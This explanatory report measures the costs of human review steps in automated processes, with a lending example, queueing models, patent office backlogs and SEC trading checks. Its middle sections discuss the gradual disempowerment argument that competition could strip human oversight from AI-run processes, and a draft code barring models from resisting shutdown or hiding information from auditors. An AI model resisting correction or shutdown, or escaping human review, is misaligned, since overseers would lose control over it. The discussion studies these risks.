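# The measured cost of human decision points in competitive automated processes

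## Human decision points and what they can cost

A human decision point is a step in an automated process where a person must approve, reject or change the outcome. Banks, social networks and software teams all run processes that computers could complete alone, and many keep such a step to catch mistakes and to make someone answerable for the result. The step also costs money and takes time, and a firm with competitors has good reason to ask how much, since a rival may do without it.

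When someone applies for a loan online, software pulls the credit record, compares the stated income with bank statements and computes a score within about a minute. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether the lender should take the risk, then has to read the file and sign it before the lender pays out any money. This is blocking review, meaning that the process cannot continue until the review is done.

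### The four costs

Some invented figures help distinguish the costs. Suppose the lender receives 60 applications a day and employs three underwriters, who each work eight hours a day and need 20 minutes per application. Together they can review 72 applications a day.

A human decision point can add latency, the time between a request and the response. A loan application that takes a minute without an underwriter may take a day with one, even though reading it takes only 20 minutes, because files arrive in bunches, at night and on weekends, and sit in a queue. Queueing theory has formulas for how the wait grows as reviewers approach full load. Some applicants accept another lender's offer while they wait.

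**Reviewers' labor.** At $45 an hour, 20 minutes of reading costs $15. But the lender pays its underwriters $1,080 a day whether or not files come in, so the labor for each of the day's 60 files costs $18.

**Lost throughput.** Throughput is the number of items a process completes per unit of time. At 60 applications a day, the underwriters delay decisions but don't reduce throughput, because they still complete 60 files a day. In a busy month with 100 applications a day, the software could still score them all, but 28 files a day pile up unread by the underwriters.

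**False holds.** A false hold is a correct item that a review delays or rejects. Here, that means a sound borrower whom the underwriter turns down or delays by asking for an unnecessary payslip. The ordinary wait in the queue affects every file, so it counts as waiting time. False holds are the hardest of the four to measure, because a lender never finds out whether a loan it refused would have been repaid.

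A firm can reduce one of these costs by increasing another. Two more underwriters would clear the busy month's 100 files but raise the daily wage bill to $1,800. The existing three could clear them at no extra wage by spending 14 minutes on each file, but they would probably get more of them wrong. A low figure for one cost therefore means little without figures for the others. It is also easy to count the same loss twice. If an applicant gives up in the queue, the lender should record the lost loan under waiting or throughput, but not both.

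This list omits the benefit of the check. How much the lender saves depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong items that a review stops. If the underwriters stop one loan a week that would have lost the lender $20,000, they save more than their $5,400 in weekly wages. At a lender with safer applicants, the same three people would cost just as much but save less. An estimate that combines the cost of a check with the losses it prevents is therefore hard to apply to another firm.

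### Three arrangements that share a name

People often describe all of this as keeping a "human in the loop". The phrase has spread well beyond engineering. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI, notes that it appears even in US policy on nuclear weapons. It generally implies some direct human involvement but doesn't specify how much. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics, calls the phrase ambiguous because many who use it never define which loop they mean. *Four arrangements, one name*, from the software vendor Prove AI, counts at least four practices under the label. They differ in when a person gets involved, what fraction of the work that person handles, and whether the action has already happened by then.

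Those differences decide which costs a firm pays. For that purpose three arrangements matter most.

In the first type, a person decides each case, as the underwriter does, and all four costs can arise. AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses "human-in-the-loop" only for this type. The consultancy ML6 calls it mandatory approval, in which "nothing happens automatically".

In after-the-fact review, the system acts and a person checks the action later. A lender, for example, pays out a loan within a minute, and an auditor reads the file the following week. This adds labor but no delay, and the lender can limit the labor by having the auditor read only one file in twenty. But the money has already gone out by the time of the review, so the review protects the lender only if it can reverse the payment or learn enough from one bad loan to refuse the next.

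In the remaining arrangement, a machine applies limits that people set. For example, a credit committee decides that nobody below a certain score gets a loan, and software enforces the cutoff. If five committee members meet for two hours a quarter, they use ten hours of human time, compared with roughly 1,500 hours for the three underwriters over the same quarter. The check itself takes a fraction of a second. False holds still occur, because any cutoff refuses some people who would have repaid. Nobody judges the individual applicant, because the committee considered only a class of borrowers.

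Live monitoring, which AI Forum calls "human-on-the-loop", falls between these. A person watches the system and can step in. That person is paid all day but delays only the cases where he or she intervenes.

A lender with underwriters and a lender with a quarterly committee could both claim to have a human in the loop while paying very different amounts for it. Treating different kinds of human involvement as the same is most misleading with evidence from electronic trading, where researchers can time events very finely. That evidence mostly concerns preset limits. A risk manager enters a ceiling on the size or price of orders, and software checks every order against that ceiling before sending it. No person reads the individual orders. The measured cost of such a check is therefore the cost of delay in a market where delay is unusually expensive. It excludes reviewers' wages, reading time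 and human error, so it doesn't measure the cost of human judgment. Multiplying the cost of a microsecond's delay in trading also wouldn't give the cost of a day's delay in lending, where the applicant may not mind waiting.

### Why the size of the cost matters

A lender might let its underwriters go because they are too expensive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many such choices could together cause people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, perhaps permanently.

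States and firms serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they depend on human labor and thought. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need staff, which limits how far either can drift from what people want. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, that dependence ends, and people lose much of the leverage behind their deliberate steering.

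Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, which would put competitive pressure on firms to delegate authority to them as well as routine tasks. A company that kept strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". Investors also favor firms that rely on AI, because an AI system can be copied for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people face payroll contributions, taxes and labor standards that have few equivalents for software. Firms that expect to automate a task also stop training people to do it. If this happened with review, reviewers would become scarcer and less practiced, which would raise the cost of a human decision point and probably lower its catch rate.

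This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. One lender asks its AI to release loans without an underwriter's signature. That lender now answers applicants in a minute and saves $18 a file. Its rivals lose applicants, so they give their own systems the same instruction. Every system has done what its user asked, and the whole market has lost its underwriters, although perhaps no lender intended that. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent the outcome.

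They also make a separate claim that AI labor will likely be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee, so close supervision may fail. This claim is about the catch rate, while the claim about competition is about the four costs. A check's cost doesn't determine how effective it is, so a measurement of delay or wages bears only on the cost.

The weak spot in the competitive argument, to my eye-level reader and to a lender alike, is the missing number.

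(Correction: the sentence just above contains a slip and should read only "The weak spot in the competitive argument is the missing number.")

Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier work for the expectation that AI will make better and faster decisions, but they do not estimate the disadvantage of keeping people involved. The size of that disadvantage matters because a firm can keep a check for decades, out of habit or to protect its reputation, if it costs a thousandth of its profit, but not if it costs a fifth and rivals have dropped theirs. The wider scenario is also disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a related account by Kasirzadeh, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Measuring the cost of review tests one step in the scenario but cannot settle that dispute.

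### AI that keeps the check in place

If obedient AI systems let the check disappear, one response is to build oversight-preserving AI systems, which keep human decision points in place even when their users want them removed. If such a system were told to release loans without a signature, it would prepare the file and wait for the underwriter to sign.

Microsoft has drafted rules that partly do this. On 14 September 2026 it opened a six-week consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers its MAI models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes a chain of command with the code at the top, then the policies of operators (the organizations that build products on the models), then the preferences of users. Models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors. Autonomous work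 has an agreed stopping condition, and a model may not continue past it without renewed authorization. A model must fail a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code.

These clauses would produce the same costs as the underwriter's signature. If an agent reaches its stopping condition at 2 a.m. and the only person who can renew its authorization comes in at 8 a.m., the firm loses six hours. If the remaining work was harmless, that delay was a false hold. If the model fails a task outright, the firm gets no result.

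The draft is only a partial example. The clauses that Hennis describes protect human control over the model, but they don't require a bank to keep its underwriters. A model could obey every shutdown command while approving loans that no person reviews. The draft also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and Microsoft was not using it to train its own models when it was published. A revised version is due toward the end of 2026 and is meant to guide development from 2027, so there is no record yet of what the rules cost the firms that work under them.

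### The competitive penalty

The competitive penalty is the profit or market share a firm loses to rivals because it keeps a check they do not. The formulas for estimating this penalty start from the difference between firms.

If one lender spends $18 a file on underwriters and its rival spends nothing, the first lender must charge more or earn less, and it may lose applicants who dislike waiting. If a law then requires both lenders to use underwriters, at the same $18 and with the same delay, the cost across the market doubles, and borrowers may well pay for it through higher interest. But neither lender loses anything to the other, so a cost that every firm bears may produce no competitive penalty.

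A law requiring human review of loan applications may put some lenders at a competitive disadvantage if the burden is uneven. A small lender with few files a day pays more per file for an underwriter who is idle part of the time, and a lender abroad may not be subject to the law.

Even when one firm keeps the check and its rival drops it, the penalty for keeping it may not equal its cost. A day's delay loses a lender no business if applicants don't care whether the answer comes today or tomorrow, but where the fastest firm takes the whole prize, a tiny delay can lose all of it. The rival without underwriters also takes losses on the bad loans they would have stopped. If those losses exceed $18 a file plus the business lost to waiting and false holds, the lender that kept its underwriters does better.

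## How review capacity limits speed and output

A loan file that takes an underwriter 20 minutes to read can sit in the queue for a day. The wait depends on how busy the underwriter is and how long each file takes to read.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has the same problem on a much larger scale. Its examiners have an average of about 20 hours per application, according to Patent Progress' *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025). Applicants still waited an average of 19.9 months for a first decision in fiscal year 2024, according to USPTO's *Patent pendency goals*. The office's public records make it a useful example of an overloaded review queue, although patent examination isn't automated and the office has no competitors.

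### Little's law

Little's law connects the length of a queue with the delay in it:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the average number arriving per unit of time, and W is the average time each item spends there. If a lender receives 60 applications a day and has 90 waiting or under review on average, the average application takes a day and a half.

The proof starts with the total hours that a week's files spent in the lender's system. Dividing that total by the hours in the week gives the average number of files in the system, and dividing it by the number of files gives the average time per file. The physical reason, according to *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011), is that an item standing in a queue is also accumulating waiting time. The proof works even if files arrive unevenly and underwriters take them in any order. The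 week can also begin with leftover files, provided the lender counts them among the arrivals and counts only the hours that fall within the week.

The patent office's figures roughly fit Little's law. The office had about 800,000 unexamined applications in fiscal 2024 and made nearly 545,000 first decisions, which implies a wait of 17.6 months, compared with the reported 19.9. The law is exact only when all the averages cover the same items over the same period, and these figures don't quite meet that condition.

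Little's law relates measured quantities. To predict how much longer the queue will get if applications rise by 10%, the lender also needs a model of how queues form.

### How two minutes become forty

In the simplest model, a single reviewer takes items from one queue. The average time an item spends in the system, including the review itself, is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the service rate, the number of items the reviewer can handle per hour, and λ is again the arrival rate. A reviewer who needs two minutes per item can handle 30 an hour. If 24 arrive each hour, the average item takes a sixth of an hour, or 10 minutes, of which eight are waiting. At 28.5 arrivals an hour it takes 40 minutes. Arrivals have risen by 19% and the delay has quadrupled.

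Utilization, the share of the reviewer's available time taken up by arriving work, has meanwhile risen from 80% to 95%. At 99%, the average item takes three hours and 20 minutes. The delay rises so steeply because a reviewer can't save up idle time. If nothing arrives for ten minutes and then six items arrive together, most of them have to wait. A reviewer with little spare time takes a long while to clear each backlog.

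When 30 or more items arrive an hour, the average delay never levels off. At 33 an hour, the backlog grows by about three items an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour shift, for as long as the arrival rate and review capacity stay the same.

*The Approval Queue That Became Your Critical Path*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a team of three who reviewed about 200 AI outputs an hour and had 14,000 pending after 48 hours. At that rate, the last item in line would wait 70 hours. The post reports an average delay of six and a half hours, which is hard to reconcile with Little's law. If the backlog grew steadily, it averaged 7,000 items while about 490 arrived each hour, so the average item spent about 14 hours in the queue during those two days. The post doesn't name the company, and the story is best taken as an illustration.

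### Uneven work, more reviewers and nights off

The formula holds for one reviewer and a constant average arrival rate, with items that arrive independently of one another and never leave the queue unreviewed. Review times must follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for people reviewing AI work:

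wait before review = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is utilization, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. If review times are exponentially distributed, c² is 1, and adding the average review time to the wait gives the simpler formula.

If every review took exactly two minutes, c² would be zero, and the average time in the system at 24 arrivals an hour would fall from 10 minutes to six. If 19 reviews in 20 took one minute and the other took 21, the average review would still take two minutes, but the average item would spend 25 minutes in the system because everything behind a long review has to wait for it.

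Bursts of arrivals have a similar effect. If an agent delivers its 24 items all at once at the start of each hour, and each takes exactly two minutes to review, the average item is finished after 25 minutes. The reviewer is still idle for the last 12 minutes of the hour.

Several reviewers who share a queue decide items sooner than one does, because an item waits only when all of them are busy. At 80% utilization, two reviewers reduce the average time to a decision from 10 minutes to 5.6, and ten reduce it to about 2.4. A large firm can therefore keep its reviewers as busy as a small firm does and still answer faster. Sharing doesn't increase the number of items each reviewer can handle, so a backlog still grows if ten reviewers receive more than 300 items an hour.

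Reviewers' nights off usually matter more than any of this. Suppose agents submit eight items an hour around the clock, or 192 a day, to one reviewer who works eight hours and can handle 240. Each morning 128 items are waiting, and the reviewer needs almost six hours to catch up. An average of about 58 items are in the system over the whole day, so by Little's law the average item spends a little over seven hours there, including its two-minute review. If the reviewer also takes weekends off, 1,344 items arrive each week against a capacity of 1,200, so the backlog grows by 144 items a week.

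### The serial limit on speed-up

Review limits the gain from automation even when there is no queue. Suppose a ten-hour job includes one hour of review, and an agent cuts the other nine hours to six minutes. That part is 90 times faster, but the whole job still takes an hour and six minutes, which is only about 9 times faster. Even an agent that finished its part instantly would make the job only 10 times faster, because the review would still take an hour.

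Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If review takes up a share r of the original time and the agent speeds up the rest by a factor s, then

speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

which can never exceed 1/r. Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, carries it over to AI agents, with the work that needs human thought as the part that extra agents can't speed up. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies it to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. If an expert reviews every output, the review time alone limits GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times.

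Amdahl's law leaves out the queue that a fast agent can create. A person who needed nine hours to prepare each job sent the reviewer less than one a day. An agent that needs six minutes can send ten an hour, but the reviewer, who spends an hour on each, can complete only eight in an eight-hour day. If a finished job waits seven hours for review, it takes 8.1 hours in all, only 1.9 hours less than the original ten.

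More accurate AI may shorten review. In Lijo's model of a worker who checks only for as long as it is worthwhile, each tenfold fall in the AI's error rate shortens the review by the same amount, about 11.5 minutes if an error takes five minutes to find on average. Eventually errors become so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. This result is theoretical and assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate.

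### What firms do when the queue grows

A firm whose reviewers can't keep up has four common responses, and each affects the catch rate as well as the four costs.

| Response | Waiting | Labor | Throughput | False holds | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire reviewers | Falls once they are trained | Rises | Rises | Same share of items | Same, if new reviewers are as good |
| Review less carefully | Falls, unless missed errors return as work | Falls per item | Rises | Could rise or fall | Falls |
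| Review a sample | None for items outside the sample | Falls if the firm cuts hours | Rises | Fall | Falls |
| Route items around the reviewer | None for exempt items | Falls if the firm cuts hours | Rises | Depend on the rule that replaces review | Depends on which items are exempt |

At 33 items an hour, hiring a second reviewer would cut the delay to about three minutes, but the two reviewers would spend 45% of their time idle. At the underwriters' wage of $45 an hour, review would cost $2.73 an item, compared with $1.50 for one fully occupied reviewer.

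A small shortfall in review capacity accumulates, as it did at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). *Improving patent inventory and pendency* (USPTO, 2025) reports that filings of ordinary (utility) patent applications rose by about 3.7% from 2021 through 2024, while the unexamined backlog rose by about 21.7% because examining capacity had not kept up. The backlog peaked at about 838,000 applications in January 2025. By April 2026, the office was making more first decisions than it received applications, for the first time in nearly a decade, and the backlog had fallen to 776,995 (USPTO, 2026). Citing its own studies, the office estimated that shortening the wait by a week adds about $35,000 to a company's value on average.

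The recovery may not last. *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11% since January 2025 even as the backlog shrank. The patent office had required examiners to review more applications and had cut their training. Annual attrition had reached 7.6%, up from 2.9% in fiscal 2020. Unless attrition falls, GAO does not expect the office to reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 unexamined applications before 2031.

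Hiring more reviewers also helps only for a limited time if the work grows at a compound rate. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calculates that when review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. The argument is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit work for review. A firm that decides how many agents to run has more control over its reviewers' workload.

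Review can become less careful without any decision by management. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a sensible reviewer with a long queue checks fewer drafts, because time spent on one delays all the others. In their example, the reviewer first checks any draft with more than an 11% chance of containing an error. When risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens and the cutoff rises to 33%, so the reviewer stops checking drafts whose risk falls between the two cutoffs.

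The model has no supporting field data, but patent examiners behave similarly. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. The examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office's grant rate would fall by roughly 14 percentage points if every examiner had as much time per application as those in one junior grade. Promotion changes more than an examiner's time per application, so time pressure may not explain the whole effect. Still, nearly 50 examiners in focus groups for GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025) said they put output ahead of quality.

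Examiners in a hurry granted more, which probably meant fewer false holds. A reviewer who expects blame for every mistake might reject more instead.

Missed errors can also make the queue longer. Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks that people do by hand in an hour with AI drafts that take half an hour to review, where 15% of the drafts contain errors that reviewers miss and that later need long repairs. The AI route takes an average of 51 minutes of human time per task. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, it waits 42 minutes for attention under the AI route, compared with 33 when people do everything by hand. The AI route shortens waits only when the workload would keep a manual team busy more than about 76% of the time.

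If the reviewer facing 33 items an hour checks a random half of them, those items take about 4.4 minutes on average and the rest go straight through. This also halves the number of errors the review catches. A firm that wants to check less needs evidence that errors are rare, which requires checking many items. By Lijo's calculation, 352 drafts in a row would have to pass without a defect before a firm could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.85% are defective.

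*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, recommends letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review those that are irreversible, novel or high in impact. This can save a lot of labor and time, but its effect on losses depends on how well the firm chooses which actions to exempt from review. Staff may also bypass review unofficially by moving work to a channel that has no check, in which case the firm gets faster answers without having decided which risks it accepts.

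A firm that won't weaken its review and can't hire reviewers fast enough has to slow the work down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load per reviewer, above which the firm adds reviewers, delays requests or pauses low-priority agents. Naito also proposes capping the work admitted to review, and cites the preprint server arXiv, which in 2026 limited each submitter to two papers a month. A cap keeps the review as careful as before but reduces output. If a firm's agents could produce 100 items an hour and it limits them to 24 so that one reviewer can keep up, it loses 76 items an hour that a rival without the review could sell.

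## Order checks and kill switches in electronic trading

A trading algorithm can send 1,000 orders a second. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each one, a broker would need 120,000 reviewers to keep up with it. Brokers in US stocks instead use software to check every order against preset limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has required this since 2011 under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

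Only brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a hedge fund that wants to trade there uses a broker's connection. The broker is legally responsible for every order that carries its identifier. Before the SEC's market access rule, some brokers offered "naked" or unfiltered access, in which a customer's orders went to the exchange without any check by the broker. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, compared this to giving your car keys to a friend without a license, according to Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013).

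When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2010) gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. The algorithm would send $720 million of unwanted orders in two minutes.

### An order's path through the checks

Suppose a hedge fund's computer sends its broker an order to buy 5,000 shares at $20, worth $100,000. The broker's software confirms that the order comes from an authorized account. It checks whether the stock is on a restricted list of securities that the broker or the customer may not trade. It also checks legal conditions, such as whether the exchange has halted trading in the stock.

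The software also compares the order with the fund's credit limit. When brokers trade for themselves, they apply a capital limit instead. Orders count toward the limit as soon as the customer enters them, because many open orders could all become trades within moments. If the fund already has $950,000 of exposure and a limit of $1 million, the software rejects the new order. Some strategies involve canceling most orders before they execute, so the SEC lets brokers count only part of an open order's value if a sound model supports the discount.

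A credit limit can cause false holds. In one of the SEC's examples, a broker splits a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges. The broker can't move unused credit between exchanges, so it has to refuse a $300,000 order at any of them, even if the customer has no other orders open.

Error filters check orders for implausible prices and sizes. A trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 might type 2 shares at $2,000, and a filter that compares orders with the current market price would reject the order. Duplicates are harder to recognize, because a fast trading firm may have good reason to send many similar orders. A securities industry group warned the SEC that brokers could reject orders that weren't duplicates. The SEC left the settings to brokers and suggested that a filter for a high-frequency trader might be more tolerant than one for individual investors.

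If the order passes and leads to a trade, the broker's surveillance staff immediately receive a report. They can look for manipulation afterward, so this part of the rule doesn't slow the order.

### Where people act

People set the limits. The SEC expects a broker to study a customer's finances and trading patterns before choosing a credit limit, and to adjust the limit when circumstances change. Customers may add stricter limits but can't loosen the broker's. The SEC estimated that setting the limits would initially take each broker's lawyer and compliance manager ten hours in total and cost the broker about $2,640.

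Employees also judge some individual orders. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes "hard" blocks, which reject an order outright, and "soft" blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA recommends that the employee record the reason and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. A soft block is a blocking review, like an underwriter's signature, but prices can move while the employee decides. The guidance has no figures on how many orders wait or for how long, so the cost of this step, the only one where a person examines a single order, is the hardest to estimate.

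Employees may also have to respond when a customer nears its credit limit during the day and asks for a higher one. FINRA has found firms that didn't require approval for such increases, or didn't make sure that temporarily raised limits returned to their old values. Other firms set limits that were unreasonable for their business or exempted certain types of order from their price filters. Software takes just as long to check an order against a limit far above the customer's normal trading as against a tight one, but the high limit catches very few errors.

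Finally, the broker's chief executive has to certify the controls once a year, which doesn't delay any orders. The SEC valued the five hours certification takes at $20,275, more than half of the $34,800 it expected an average broker to spend each year on legal and compliance work.

### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a firm, a customer or a single algorithm from trading. It blocks new orders and usually cancels those still waiting at the exchange. It can't undo completed trades, so a firm that has bought shares by mistake still has to sell them, possibly at a loss. A supervisor can trigger it by hand, or software can do so when losses or order volumes reach a preset level. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 doesn't mention kill switches by name, but the agency wanted surveillance staff to receive immediate trade reports partly so they could halt suspicious trading.

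A kill switch normally adds almost no delay, because orders don't wait for a person to approve them. But if a supervisor stops an algorithm that was working properly, every good order it would have sent is a false hold. Stopping a faulty algorithm late can also be harmful. The one in the SEC's example sends $6 million of orders a second, so a supervisor who takes 30 seconds to notice the problem and press the button lets through $180 million of orders. Preset limits therefore have to prevent most of the damage, and the supervisor has to catch the failures they miss.

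Order checks and kill switches both failed at Knight Capital, then one of the largest brokers in US stocks. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the firm sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. In its 2013 order, the SEC found that the firm lacked adequate controls to stop orders once its exposure passed its capital limits. Automated emails had referred to the fault before the market opened, but staff didn't act on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

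The rule had been in force for a year, so a legal duty to have checks evidently doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. A broker also can't estimate from one disaster how much its own checks will save, because that depends on how often such failures happen. Smaller losses also occur. The SEC cites Southwest Securities, which announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss in 2009 after weak controls let another broker trade far beyond its credit limit.

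### What the checks cost brokers

The SEC's 2010 estimates of the technology cost were much lower than those of the brokers who would have to pay it.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost per broker |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Average cost of building or upgrading the checks | $51,000 once |
| SEC | Average cost of maintaining them | $47,300 a year |
| SEC | Renting checks from a vendor for two trading venues | $96,000 a year |
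| One commenter | Building or buying the technology | $500,000 to $1 million a year |
| Another commenter | Maintenance by outside vendors | More than $1 million a year |
| A third commenter | Building the systems | More than $2 million a year |

Much of the gap between the SEC's estimate and the commenters' comes from averaging. The SEC assumed that 95% of brokers already had most of the checks and needed only a two-week upgrade, at about $39,500. The other 5% would need three months to build a system from scratch, at about $270,400. The $51,000 average is a poor guide for a broker that starts with nothing. Even the higher figure is well below what the commenters expected, but the rule would cost them money, which gave them a reason to estimate high. Both sides offered forecasts, not measurements of what brokers spent under the rule.

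More recent official figures are still estimates. PRIA's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) summarizes a July 2025 notice in which the SEC expected 500 brokers to each spend 160 hours a year on the rule, at about $448 an hour, plus $20,500 on hardware and software. That is about $92,000 per broker and $46 million in total. In 2010, the SEC had expected 1,375 brokers to each spend about $82,000 a year, including compliance work, or $112.9 million in total.

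The $20,500 for hardware and software is the same as in 2010, so the SEC probably reused it without checking what brokers now pay. The smaller number of brokers also isn't a measure of how many firms the rule drove out, since firms merge and close for many reasons and the SEC may have counted them differently.

Even at the highest estimate, $2 million a year, a broker that handles a million orders a day pays less than a cent per order, compared with $18 a file for the lender's underwriters. But most of the cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small broker's revenue. The SEC acknowledged that the rule might lead small brokers to merge, which could reduce competition and raise prices for customers.

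### How much delay the checks add

The published figures for the speed of the checks come mostly from companies selling products or services. *Delaying The Inevitable*, a 2011 article in the trade publication A-Team Insight, reports that Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Nomura claimed their checks added only two or three microseconds (millionths of a second). Fixnetix, a technology vendor, claimed its hardware could run more than 20 checks in under 100 nanoseconds (0.1 microseconds). These companies were competing for customers who care about speed, and the article describes no independent test.

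The route to the exchange can add far more delay than the check itself. WatersTechnology's *Aite* reports an estimate from the research firm Aite that ordinary direct market access, in which orders pass through the broker's own systems, took an average of four to eight milliseconds, more than a thousand times as long as the checks the banks advertised. A customer sending orders straight to the exchange could therefore lose much more time if the broker rerouted them through its existing systems than if it added a fast filter to the direct route.

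### What happened to the market

Under the rule, the SEC required checks on individual stock orders from 14 July 2011 and checks on total credit and capital from 30 November. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty et al., 2021) used the November date as a natural experiment, an outside change that lets researchers compare behavior before and after it.

They expected the delay to matter because of how market makers make money. A market maker posts prices at which it will buy and sell, and keeps the difference. Suppose it offers shares at $20.01 and news arrives that makes them worth $20.03. A fast trader who buys before the market maker can withdraw its offer gains two cents a share at the market maker's expense. Economists call this adverse selection. Market makers recover these losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so everyone else pays more to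 trade. If a check slows the fast trader, the market maker has a better chance of changing its price in time.

The study's internet appendix covers 120 US stocks, split equally among large, medium and small companies, from October 2011 through January 2012. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between stocks, a trend over time, and changes in share price, volatility and turnover.

| Measure | Change after 30 November 2011 |
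|---|---|
| Share of trades that hit a new best price 100 to 200 microseconds after it appeared | Down 2.1 percentage points |
| Share that took more than 900 microseconds | Up 2.5 percentage points |
| Price quotes | Down about 24% |
| Trades | Down about 15% |
| Price impact over 15 seconds, a measure of adverse selection | Down 0.007% of the share price, from an average of 0.044% |
| Effective spread, a measure of trading cost | Down 0.004% of the share price, from an average of 0.067% |
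| Realized spread, what market makers keep after adverse selection | No significant change |

Trading costs fell by roughly 6%, or about 40 cents on $10,000 of shares. Market makers lost less to fast traders but earned no more overall, so the saving went to the people who traded with them. An earlier draft of the study, which Themis Trading quoted in 2013, put the fall in effective spreads at 9.6%.

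The slowdown is larger than the brokers' claims suggest. A check that adds two or three microseconds would move very few trades from the 100-to-200-microsecond group to the slowest one. Either many brokers' checks took much longer than the advertised ones, or some of the fastest traders stopped trading, so slower traders made up more of the market. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the checks both added latency and forced some speed-dependent strategies out of the market.

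The checks became compulsory for every US stock on the same day, so other events that winter could also explain the fall in trading costs. The researchers repeated the analysis around 30 November 2012, when no such rule took effect, and found no significant change in price impact. They also compared 80 of the medium and small US stocks with Canadian stocks of similar size that didn't trade in the United States. A cruder estimate of trading costs, based on daily high and low prices, fell by 0.26% of the share price in the US group and by 0.09% in the Canadian group. About a third of the US decline on that measure may therefore have had other causes.

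Price impact did not fall around the first stage of the rule in July 2011, according to the appendix. The result therefore applies to the November checks on total credit and capital, and not necessarily to every part of Rule 15c3-5.

The benefit also seems to come from the delay rather than from the checks stopping bad orders. The stock exchange IEX deliberately delays orders by 350 microseconds. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, studied the period when IEX became a national exchange and phased in trading alphabetically by stock symbol, so stocks with the delay could be compared with those not yet phased in. Trading costs and adverse selection fell on average, but the effects on how well prices reflected information were mixed.

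Delay helped in these markets because it protected people who post prices against faster traders. Nobody gets that benefit when a sound loan waits a day for an underwriter.

### Who lost, and the pressure to drop the checks

Much of the market's gain came at the expense of the fast traders. When a check lets a market maker withdraw an outdated price, the trader who would have taken it loses a profit, and other investors eventually pay less to trade. The data cover quotes and trades rather than firms' accounts, so they don't measure the profits that speed-dependent firms lost or the revenue that a fraction of a second is worth.

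One commenter told the SEC that the delay from the checks would make some small trading firms' algorithms ineffective and their businesses unviable. On the day the November checks took effect, Adam Afshar, who ran the automated trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, warned that brokers would be able to trade faster than their customers (Flanagan, 2011, *Market Access Rule Debated*). The rule also covers brokers' own trading, but a broker can build the checks into its own system, while its customers have to use whatever the broker provides. Another commenter expected some algorithmic trading firms to register as brokers to avoid the extra delay.

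Before the rule, brokers that insisted on checks competed with rivals that offered access without them. The SEC cites an estimate by Aite that this unfiltered, or "naked", access carried 38% of US stock trading volume. That commonly cited figure is the top of the range given by the broker Lime Brokerage, 10% to 38%. The SEC warned that without a rule, brokers that had refused to offer naked access because of the risk could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it anyway.

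That warning describes the competitive penalty well, but it is a regulator's judgment, not a measurement. The SEC gave no count of cautious brokers that had lost customers or changed their minds. Customers also had reasons other than speed to use a broker's identifier and bypass its systems. They could keep their strategies confidential, pay lower commissions, and combine their orders with other firms' to qualify for volume discounts at the exchange. The delay from checks therefore can't account for all of the 38%.

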